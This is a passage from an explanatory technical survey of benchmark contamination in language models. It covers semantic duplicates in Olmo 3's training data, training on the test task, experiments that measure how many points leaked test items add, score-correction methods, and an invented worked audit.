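Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 again lists CharXiv among its benchmarks but not MMMU-Pro. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists neither. Developers also drop tests that have become too easy, so a missing benchmark is not by itself a sign of contamination.

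### How a comparison with new items goes wrong

Unequal difficulty is the most common problem. Counting the steps in a solution helps, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the count is only a rough guide. A better check is to give both sets to people and to a reference model similar in ability to the audited model. If the reference model also loses 5 points on the new items, 5 points of the audited model's drop probably come from difficulty. A reference model that gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong is of little use.

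New items may also cover newer topics. Suppose an auditor tests for contamination of a 2020 medical exam with questions from this year's exam. Some answers will depend on drugs or guidelines that appeared after the model's training cutoff, so its score will fall even if it never saw the old exam. Writing new questions about the old material is safer. The model has probably read that material, but that will help it on both the old and the new questions.

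The people who write the new items may use shorter sentences, different names or more obvious wrong options than the original writers did, even with the same instructions. Today's crowd workers may also have a language model write the items, which would add cues that the old set never had. People could barely tell GSM1k from GSM8K, but a text-only classifier, like the one recommended for membership tests, may detect differences that people miss. If it does, the auditor should find out which features it uses and whether they affect difficulty.

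Finally, the new set may have unintentionally lost the old cues, which the auditor can check with a partial-input baseline. The hypothesis-only classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on SNLI scored 67% on the original test items. If the same classifier, without further training, also scores about 67% on the new items, they still contain the cues it uses, and losing those cues is unlikely to explain a drop in the audited model's score. If it scores only 50%, the new set is missing some of the cues, and the auditor can't attribute the whole drop to contamination.

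A private set also loses value with use, because testing a model through a company's online service means sending the company the questions. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that developers would train on the questions, but held back a few finished problems in case they did. An auditor who plans to use a set more than once should do the same, and later compare scores on the used and unused problems.

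## When training teaches the style of a benchmark

A matched fresh set shows how much a model gained from the particular items it saw. It can miss what the model learned from those items about the benchmark's format, typical problems or cues, because that knowledge also helps on new items.

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) report an extreme case in *When Benchmarks Leak*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions mixed with some TruthfulQA items, each repeated three times, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on general instructions alone. The leak raised accuracy from 28.7% to 97.6% on the leaked items and from 26.9% to 86.1% on unseen TruthfulQA items. An auditor comparing leaked with unseen items would find a gap of 11.5 points, although the leak had added 69 points on the leaked items and 59 on the unseen ones. On MMLU, the same treatment added only 7 points on unseen items.

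Cues in the answer choices may explain the difference between the two benchmarks, because Chandak and colleagues' choices-only classifiers beat random guessing by far more on TruthfulQA than on MMLU. A model trained on leaked TruthfulQA items could learn these cues and use them on the remaining items. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation, so it is still speculative. If it is right, most of the inflation depended on both a leak and an artifact, and the extra points can't be cleanly divided between them.

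### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

Training data can also give a model this kind of practice without containing the test items themselves. A semantic duplicate is a training example with the same content or solution as a test item but different wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call training on such examples soft contamination. They looked for it in the data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish what they trained it on. The search covered a random 1% of the pretraining text and all the later data that turned the base model into an assistant, about 260 GB in total. It had four steps:

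1. An embedding model turned each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lay close together.
2. For each test item, the researchers kept the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets.
3. Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 of these per dataset. A text counted as a duplicate if it posed the same task, posed a more general one, or supplied the key insight.
4. Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had flagged.

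Every item in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces items, which come from programming contests.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the pretraining text and the first judge missed some duplicates. But the figures could also be too high. One accepted pair out of as many as 500 is enough to count an item as duplicated, so even rare false positives could add up if both judges make them. When the researchers looked only at the closest matches, they found duplicates for about 90% of MBPP items and 28% of CodeForces items, so the MBPP result is more secure.

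The definition is also broad. Only about a quarter of the CodeForces pairs and a fifth of the MBPP pairs restate or paraphrase the test item in the same language. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems are different but have the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP item is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes the second. Another item is to find the volume of a sphere. Its duplicate is a C-style function that uses the same formula but gives the wrong volume, because the language rounds 4/3 down to 1. It would be hard to collect a useful body of programming text without any such duplicates.

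Filters that compare wording remove few of these examples. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the confirmed pairs. The 50-character search from GPT-4 removed the most, 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% and 0.04%, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, which may have removed some of the easier cases before this test.

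Some developers now also check for similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items using exact matching, near-duplicate search and a semantic assessment. That makes about 5 million possible pairs, far fewer than for a pretraining corpus.

The search also found a clear case of test-set contamination. ZebraLogic consists of 1,000 logic puzzles that involve filling in a grid from clues. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of them, including at least 70% of those with grids of 4×4 or larger. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

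Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to the copies. But the score had risen by 10.4 points in the previous stage, where they found no duplicates, so ordinary improvement could also explain the 4.5-point rise.

### What the duplicates do to scores

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, then tested it on the original items from both halves.

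They also tested each model on a control benchmark from a related field: TrueDetective (mystery stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (another set of Python exercises) for MBPP. They call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to a benchmark's unseen items but not to related benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark and training | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control before | Control after |
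|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

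MuSR shows the effect most clearly. The subset used here has 250 murder mysteries, each written from a logic tree that records the facts about two suspects. To make the semantic duplicates in the table, the researchers changed all the facts about the innocent suspect and had a language model write a new story. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves, so a matched fresh set would have shown no gap.

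Some of the gain came from the stories themselves, and some came from the teacher's worked reasoning, which showed the model how to approach such stories. In another run with exact copies, the model reached 87.1% with reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5 but 82.5% with reasoning from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

The other two benchmarks don't follow this pattern. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases barely helped, and combining paraphrases with reordered clues and substituted categories lowered accuracy by almost 9 points on both halves. Many of the "unseen" puzzles had also been in Olmo 3's original training data. On MBPP, the 7-point gain on unseen items is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent.

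As another check, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned on the non-duplicate training texts closest to the test items. This did not produce comparable gains, and they conclude that similarity of topic is not enough to produce them. For MuSR, however, even the closest texts were not very similar to the test items, and none resembled a MuSR mystery. The check therefore can't separate the effect of duplicating test items from the effect of practising on any stories of the same kind. The equal gains on the two halves suggest that practice was enough, since the training stories duplicated nothing in the unseen half.

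A further experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. To match this rate for MuSR, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates of each of the 125 seen items. The table gives accuracy in percent after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Half | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
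|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised all three models' scores by 10 to 11 points on the unseen half and 13 to 17 points on the seen half, so comparing the two halves would reveal only 3 to 6 points of the inflation. When trained on exact copies, the two Qwen models scored almost perfectly on the seen half and far lower on the unseen half, so testing on a fresh set would expose the contamination at once.

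The amount of duplication is realistic for simple Python exercises, which are common on the web, but less so for murder mysteries. The researchers found no MuSR duplicates in the data they searched. The Olmo result is also less certain than the other two, because the duplicates had made no difference on unseen items after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

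The evidence that these gains stay within one benchmark is weaker. Spiesberger and colleagues call their controls imperfect. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice with logic puzzles to help with those. Semantic duplicates raised the score on HumanEval, the closest match of the three, by almost 12 points. The experiments show that practice can raise scores on unseen items, but not how far the improvement extends beyond the benchmark.

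### Giving every model the same practice

Developers often prepare models for a type of task without using any test items. They may add questions and answers to the pretraining text, or choose a mix of data because it leads to better benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They measured its effect on 56 base models by fitting the equation

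A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε.

A is accuracy, C is pretraining computation, cₑ is the point where models begin to beat guessing, r is the accuracy of guessing and ε is random error. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark. As a check, they fine-tuned copies of older models and left the originals unchanged. The copies then led the originals by 9 and 22 points, but these leads almost disappeared when both groups were fine-tuned further.

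The newer models could also have had an advantage because they had memorized MMLU items, so the researchers changed the format of the test. In a cloze test, the model sees the question without the list of options, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In the cloze format, the newer models' lead on MMLU fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. They had almost no lead on ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote the same items as multiple choice. Remembering an item's content should help in both formats, so the advantage came mostly from skill at multiple-choice questions.

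The adjustment can change which models look best. Before it, Qwen 1.5 was ahead of Llama 2, and Pythia did no better than guessing on either benchmark. Afterwards, all three families scored about the same for a given amount of pretraining computation. Newer models can still be an improvement. Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B, which needed similar computation to train but costs far more to run.

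*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends training models for a task before testing them on it as a default part of benchmarking, because related benchmarks otherwise rank the same models inconsistently. But the result can depend on the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model on four different sets of worked solutions, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points.

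Their alternative uses reinforcement learning to teach the format, and needs only one solved example. The model then practises on the test questions. It answers each question several times, and the training rewards its most frequent answer, so no answer key is needed. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training in reasoning had beaten the original by 27 points on average. After all the models practised this way, the lead nearly vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept an advantage.

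Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the published lead came from familiarity with the task. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word, so on that benchmark the practice may instead have helped the original model produce answers it had memorized. The gap was also small on AIME 2025, which came out after the model, but that result is imprecise because the test has only 30 questions.

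The adjustment removes differences in practice but not the effect of leaked answers. If one model has memorized test items, general practice won't give the others the same answers, so its remaining lead could be due to contamination or to real skill. The auditor also needs permission to train the model, which rules out most commercial ones.

### What should count as contamination

Researchers disagree about what to call a gain that doesn't carry over to related benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues count it as contamination, which follows from their definition in ConStat. Chai and colleagues apply the term more broadly, using "domain-level contamination" for training on other items from the same benchmark, whether or not the gain carries over.

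Dekoninck and colleagues give several reasons for defining contamination broadly. Readers want to know whether a score predicts performance elsewhere, and an inflated score misleads them in the same way whatever the cause. Web-scale training data contains examples of almost every task, so test items are hard to separate from practice material. The sphere function in the Olmo 3 data is one example. Developers can also inflate a score without training on test items, by choosing the model version that does best on the benchmark. Outsiders can measure an inflated score but usually can't inspect the training data. Even so, Dekoninck and colleagues consider a score's failure to carry over to another benchmark by far the least severe kind of contamination, because small differences between benchmarks can affect scores.

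Others reserve the word "contamination" for test items. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, use it for benchmark samples that end up in pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues agree that training on test data is wrong, but say that training on the test task "is not a malpractice". They argue that developers have good reason to prepare models for what users will ask of them, and that no one could enforce a ban. They compare this preparation to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up.

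A related objection is that a model with narrow skills may still be useful if its training covers the tasks people need. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this, but reply that developers should then disclose that the test resembles the training data. They add that a model that does well on familiar kinds of task may not cope with new ones.

The narrow definition is more useful in an audit because it makes contamination a factual question about the training data, which evidence can settle. Under the wide definition, a model could count as contaminated because it is unusually bad at the comparison benchmark's format. However, readers can mistake a finding of "no contamination" under the narrow definition for an endorsement of the score, so the auditor should also say whether the result holds on another benchmark.

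### Testing the same skill on another benchmark

The most useful test for this problem is a second benchmark that measures the same skill but was built by other people in a different format. Other people are less likely to have left the same cues, and practice with the original format helps less on a different one. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting such a control beside each benchmark and choosing one on which the model scores well above chance. The control should also leave room for the score to rise, and it helps to check that practicing the skill improves scores on both benchmarks.

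The auditor also needs reference models, as in ConStat, because the same improvement in a skill can raise scores on two tests by different amounts. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor by 15 points on one set of mysteries and by 2 on another. This gap is suspicious only if other models with similar gains on the first set usually gained much more on the second. Using several control benchmarks reduces the risk that one unusual benchmark determines the conclusion.

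A gain that doesn't carry over still has two possible explanations. A model that practised on MuSR might have learned to check each suspect for means, motive and opportunity, which is a sound way to solve these mysteries but may not help with stories that work differently. Or it might have learned a cue, such as a particular way the stories describe guilty suspects. Either would raise the score on new MuSR stories but not on other mysteries.

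A contrast set made by editing unseen stories, for example by moving the motive from one suspect to the other, can help distinguish the two. But the edits must leave the cue in place, and the auditor may not know what the cue is.

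## Estimating how many points exposure added

The exposure effect is a model's score minus the score it would have had without the test items in its training data. Nobody can observe the second score for a finished model, and evidence that the model has seen the items does not show how large the effect is. Researchers have therefore planted test items in training data and measured the effect on scores, and some have used such experiments to develop methods for correcting scores.

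### Storing an item and using it

In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz measured memorization and exploitation separately in one experiment. They split a benchmark's test items at random into a seen and an unseen group, so the two groups were equally difficult on average. They pretrained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with the benchmark's training items and the seen test items, labels included, then fine-tuned it on the training items as usual. Memorization is how much more often the model fills in the correct label for seen items than for unseen ones before fine-tuning. Exploitation is how much more accurate the fine-tuned model is on seen items than on unseen ones.

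One of their benchmarks was SST-5, in which models rate the sentiment of film-review sentences on a five-point scale. With 200 copies of the data, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies mixed into ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorization was still 15 points, but exploitation was below 1.

The opposite also happened when the items appeared in the first third of pretraining, where exploitation reached 17 points and exceeded memorization. When they appeared in the last third, the model memorized many labels but gained no points from them, partly because its updates were smaller by then. A memory test can therefore find memorized labels when exposure added no points, and it can understate memory when exposure added many.

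### Copies, model size and later training

Comparing seen with unseen items misses any gain that spreads to the unseen ones. Later studies avoid this by training a second model without the test items. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, did this for MATH, where a model must write out a solution. They pretrained separate models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text containing different numbers of copies of the 5,000 test problems, from 0 to 3,162.

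With up to 10 copies of the test text, scores stayed close to those of the clean models. At about 100 copies, they jumped nearly to the maximum. Yet for almost every model, a single copy lowered the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the test text) below the level the researchers estimated for unlimited training on clean text. A test based on token probabilities might therefore detect that copy even though it added almost nothing to the score.

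These copy counts don't carry over to other models, because the amount of other training text matters too. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest's. Larger models still benefited more from the same number of copies.

Longer solutions were harder to recite. A model that recalls each token with probability 0.99 gets through a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Heavily contaminated models did better than this because they became more certain as they recited. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, reduced accuracy more on longer solutions. At 316 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% at 400 tokens.

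Schaeffer and colleagues go further than their evidence when they call high sampling temperature a "truth serum" for contamination. The uncontaminated models could solve almost none of the problems, so they had little real skill for a higher temperature to preserve or damage.

Further training on fresh text weakened the effect, as expected if it dilutes the leaked items. But Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that the advantage can return. They continued the pretraining of four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items in the first 2 billion. The contaminated models' scores rose at first, then fell to about the level of otherwise identical models trained without the test items. They then trained both versions on the benchmarks' clean training splits, using either worked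 solutions or reinforcement learning. After this training, the contaminated models led by more than 2 points in all cases but one, and by up to 4.

Each gap alone is weak evidence because, at scores around 50% on GSM8K, the difference between two models has a standard error of nearly 2 points if we treat the scores as independent. The consistency across models is more convincing, and it suggests that auditors should test the finished model rather than its base model.

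After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also did better on GSM-Plus, which Kocyigit and Yildirim take as a sign of more general skill. But GSM-Plus consists of edited GSM8K problems, so memory of the originals might help there too. They saw a similar pattern on HumanEval, a separate benchmark.

Schaeffer and colleagues report that fine-tuning on MATH's training split raised loss on the test split for models that had already been trained on more than 10 copies of the test split. This doesn't contradict the other study, which used only five copies. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, whereas the other study compared it with an otherwise identical model that had not been trained on the test split.

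### The same leak can add very different amounts

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, fine-tuned four small models that could already solve some GSM8K problems. The training mixture for each model included 100 GSM8K test items and left out another 100. Fine-tuning can raise or lower accuracy on everything, so they subtracted the change in accuracy on the left-out items from the change on the leaked ones. They also tested paraphrases that the models had never seen. The table gives the effect in points, averaged over four training runs per model.

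| Model | Leaked wording | Unseen paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 |

Comparing original and reworded items would, on average, reveal only 6 of the 25 points. In the MATH experiment, by contrast, rewording the problems removed the whole gain, probably because those models could only reproduce what they had memorized, while the models here could connect a reworded problem to what they had learned.

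In one OLMo run, fine-tuning lowered the model's score on the left-out items by 34 points, so much of the 46-point effect comes from exposure preventing a drop rather than raising the score.

The measured effect also depends on the format of the leak. Opoku and Banahene leaked 100 ARC questions to StableLM with their options and the letter of the correct answer. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 22 points relative to the left-out ones. The scoring used no letters. It selected the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability, and the training had mainly taught the model to favour the first option in the list. When they leaked the same questions with the text of the correct answer instead of its letter, the effect was a gain of 49 points.

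The effect of exposure also differs between benchmarks. In a study of how later training hides contamination, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three copies of six benchmarks. It scored 10.8 points higher on average than a model fine-tuned on a similar amount of clean data. The gain was 18 points on AIME 2025 but zero on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, where both models scored 77.5%. Estimating the points gained from a number of leaked items therefore requires further evidence about the model and the test.

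### Correcting a score with planted items

A developer can collect such evidence during ordinary training. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose the following procedure:

1. Before training, choose some test items at random, insert them into the training data at known numbers of copies, and keep others out.
2. After training, calculate a membership score such as Min-K% for both groups. Fit a curve that converts the score into m, the probability that the model has seen an item.
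3. Use the items kept out to fit a second predictor, c, the probability that the model would answer an item correctly without having seen it. Another language model's confidence in the correct answer can serve as the input.
4. Apply both predictors to the remaining items and correct the score.

Let y be 1 if the model answered an item correctly and 0 if it didn't. The paper compares no correction with three ways of using m and c. To see how they differ, suppose a benchmark has 500 items, of which the model has seen 150. It gets all 150 right, but would have got only 60 right without exposure. It also gets 210 of the other 350 right. Its score is 72%, its clean score would have been 54%, and the exposure effect is 18 points. With perfect predictors, the methods give these results:

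| Method | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | average of y | 72% |
| Reweighting | Σ(1 − m)y / Σ(1 − m) | 60% |
| Imputation | average of c | 54% |
| Combined | average of mc + (1 − m)y | 54% |

Reweighting in effect drops the seen items, which gives the wrong estimate here because those items were harder than the rest. Imputation replaces every answer with the prediction c, so an error in c affects all 500 items. If c were 5 points too high on every item, imputation would give 59%. The combined method uses c only for items the model has probably seen, so the same error would give 55.5%.

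Wei and colleagues checked the methods on a pair of 8-billion-parameter models from the Hubble suite. Both models were trained on the same 500 billion tokens, but one model's training data also included test items, with up to 256 copies of each. The researchers drew many 500-item test sets in which 30% of the items were ones this model had seen, and compared each corrected score with the clean model's score. The table gives the root-mean-square error on MMLU, in points. In the last three columns, the seen items had 64 or 256 copies each and were mostly easy, medium or hard.

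| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy items | Medium items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Reweighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

The combined method works very well when exposure is heavy and unrelated to difficulty. When each leaked item appears only once in the training data, there is little to correct, and the membership score hardly distinguishes seen from unseen items. If the model saw mostly easy items, every correction makes the score less accurate, because the model would have got those items right anyway. If it saw mostly hard items, even the best method is off by more than 10 points. A developer who doesn't know which items leaked can't be sure which column applies.

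Fitting the curve for m takes only about ten planted examples, and planted Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as planted MMLU items. For a similar reweighting method, the error under heavy exposure was 5.5 points with Wikipedia passages and 4.7 with MMLU items.

The check was somewhat lenient, though. All the planted items were exact copies, so it did not test paraphrases. For unseen items, Wei and colleagues used the clean model's answers, so the simulation left out any gain that spreads from seen to unseen items. They regard such gains as generalization that needs no correction. In the TruthfulQA experiment by Chai and colleagues, a leak added 59 points on unseen items, and those points would stay in the corrected score.

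### LeakScale: every item as its own comparison

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tests each item with and without exposure, so the exposed and unexposed items don't differ in difficulty. The 2,048 items are database queries and Python functions with one value missing, and the model chooses the value from four candidates. A private table assigns the correct value to each item's code. Nothing in the question reveals it, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess.

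Singh divided the items for each language into halves A and B and trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. One adapter learned the answers to half A and the other the answers to half B, with 64 training examples per item. Each item therefore has one adapter that has seen its answer and one that has not. The estimate is

τ = average over items of (accuracy with the exposed adapter − accuracy with the other adapter).

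Both terms use the same items, so difficulty cancels out. Both also come from adapted models, which removes the general effect of fine-tuning.

| Model | Items | Unexposed (%) | Exposed (%) | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 to 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 | 5.7 to 8.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 | 9.9 to 11.5 |
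| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 | 3.0 to 5.6 |

The effect stayed about the same when Singh paraphrased the questions. It was 2.8 to 5.6 points when he renamed the tables or data fields.

The experiment shows clearly that exposure caused the gains, but the sizes of those gains mean little outside it. Singh set the strength of the adapters separately for each row of the table, so a difference between rows may come from that setting rather than from the model or the language. He also trained only one adapter per half, and the intervals don't include variation between training runs. The unexposed models can only guess, so the experiment doesn't face the usual difficulty of separating memory from skill.

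Someone with access to a model's weights could apply the design to a real benchmark by training one adapter on each half. This would show how many points a new leak would add, but not how many an earlier leak had already added. A model that had memorized the items would gain little from the training.

### Rescoring without the suspect items

An outsider who can't train the model can remove the items it seems to have memorized and recalculate the score, and developers do this too. *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on two small language models, groups benchmark questions by how much of their text also occurs in the training data, then tests whether each group's average score differs from that of a random group of the same size. Only one result was significant, for the larger model on DROP, and it disappeared when the developers required longer matches. They ran the test for both models on every benchmark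 at two match lengths, so one positive result could easily be chance.

Anthropic used a judge model to check three versions of SWE-bench for memorized fixes. It then rescored Claude Mythos Preview without the problems whose probability of memorization was above a cut-off, and repeated this across the full range of cut-offs. A cut-off of 0.7 removed 8–15% of the problems and narrowed the model's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points.

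That is good evidence that memory is not the main cause of the lead. On SWE-bench Multilingual, where the lead was smallest, Mythos Preview scored 87.3% and Opus 4.6 scored 77.8%, a difference of 9.5 points. After the removal, the lead was still at least 6 points. The retained problems make up at least 85% of the set, so they account for at least 5 points of the original lead, even if the two models would have done equally well on the removed problems without memory. This argument assumes that the judge caught most of the memorized solutions.

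However, the 3.5 points are not an estimate of the exposure effect. Suppose a model solves 94% of the suspect problems and 94% of the rest, but would have solved only 50% of the suspect ones without prior exposure to them. Removing the suspect problems leaves its score at 94%, even though, if they made up 10% of the benchmark, exposure added 4.4 points to the original score.

As Anthropic relaxed the filter and let suspect problems back in, the two older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The suspect problems were evidently harder for the older models. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the problems, but a model that is better at programming would also lose less on hard problems.

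Removing problems whose solutions look memorized can also lower the score of a model that memorized nothing. Some problems have one obvious fix, which any good programmer would write almost exactly as it appears in the reference solution. Attempts that resemble the reference solution are usually correct, so the removed problems are mostly ones the model solved. Suppose a model has seen none of 500 problems and solves 400, and 50 of its correct solutions look copied because the fix was obvious. Removing those 50 problems lowers its score from 80% to 78%. Anthropic's filter discounts such overlap and covers all the compared models' attempts, which reduces this bias but can't eliminate it.

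Chai and colleagues also object that scores on the filtered benchmark are no longer comparable with published scores on the full one, and that any leaks the detector misses still inflate the result. Suppose 30 of 100 items have leaked and each leak adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a correct answer, which inflates the score by 12 points. If the detector finds and removes 18 of the leaked items, 12 remain among 82, and the score is still almost 6 points too high.

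Wei and colleagues tested a removal rule that needs no planted items. It sets the membership-score cut-off that maximizes the estimated gain from contamination. The rule reduced the typical error on MMLU from 13.1 points to 2.1 with 64 or 256 copies, but raised it from 1.8 points to 7.4 with a single copy. Outsiders rarely know which case applies, so correcting a nearly clean score may make it much less accurate.

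A reference model that hasn't seen the benchmark helps separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty. Suppose the audited model scores 90% on the suspect items and 80% on the rest, while the reference model scores 72% and 70%. The suspect items seem to be 2 points easier, so we can attribute the other 8 points of the audited model's 10-point gap to exposure. If the suspect items are 10% of the benchmark, exposure added 0.8 points to the total score. This assumes that the difference in difficulty affects both models' scores by the same amount, which is unlikely if one of them is close to 100%. New items allow a better estimate, as the worked audit will show.

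### The corresponding subset for artifacts

An auditor can similarly look for an artifact effect by scoring the model only on items that a partial-input model gets wrong. On SNLI, the full-input model DIIN scored 13.8 points lower on the items that a hypothesis-only classifier missed than on the whole test set. This difference isn't necessarily the artifact effect.

But those items can still contain cues, and they can be harder for other reasons. For example, the bamboo-sticks premise could be paired with a new hypothesis, "The woman is not giving her sticks away." The premise says she is selling them, so the label is entailment. The classifier predicts contradiction because of the word "not", so the item joins the subset. Here the cue points to the wrong answer, so a model that gives it even a little weight will do worse than it would with no cue. The item is also harder for a model that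 ignores the cue, because the model has to handle a negation. Items with debatable labels may also be more common in the subset, since a classifier is less likely to predict an inconsistent label.

Having people answer both groups of items would show roughly how much of the gap comes from difficulty. Finding out how much of the rest comes from the artifact would then require edited premises or a benchmark with balanced cues.

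## A worked audit with numbers

This audit and all its scores are invented. A developer reports that its model scores 88% on a public benchmark of 1,000 four-option questions. An outside auditor wants to know how much of that score comes from the model having seen the test items in training and how much comes from annotation artifacts in those items.

The auditor commissions 1,000 new items matched to the 1,000 test items. The same editors then change the question in every item of both sets so that a different option becomes correct, and leave the options alone. The model takes all four sets, the two unedited and the two edited.

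| Items | Unedited | Edited | Cost of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 64% | 24 points |
| Fresh | 82% | 70% | 12 points |

### The exposure effect

The model can't have trained on the fresh items, so if the two unedited sets are equally difficult, the exposure effect is 88 − 82 = 6 points.

Part of that difference could be luck in which items the writers produced. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual calculation. A score p on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.03 points for the original set and 1.21 for the fresh one. The standard error of the difference is √(1.03² + 1.21²), or 1.59 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±3.1, so the effect is probably between 3 and 9 points.

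The formula assumes the items are independent. If several questions share a passage, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, and the true standard error is larger. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, which has many questions per passage.

### What the edits cost

The model can't have memorized answers to the fresh items, so their 12-point drop must have another cause. Either cues in the unchanged text still point to the old option, or the edits made the items harder. If the edits didn't make the items harder, the artifact effect is 82 − 70 = 12 points, with an interval of ±3.7.

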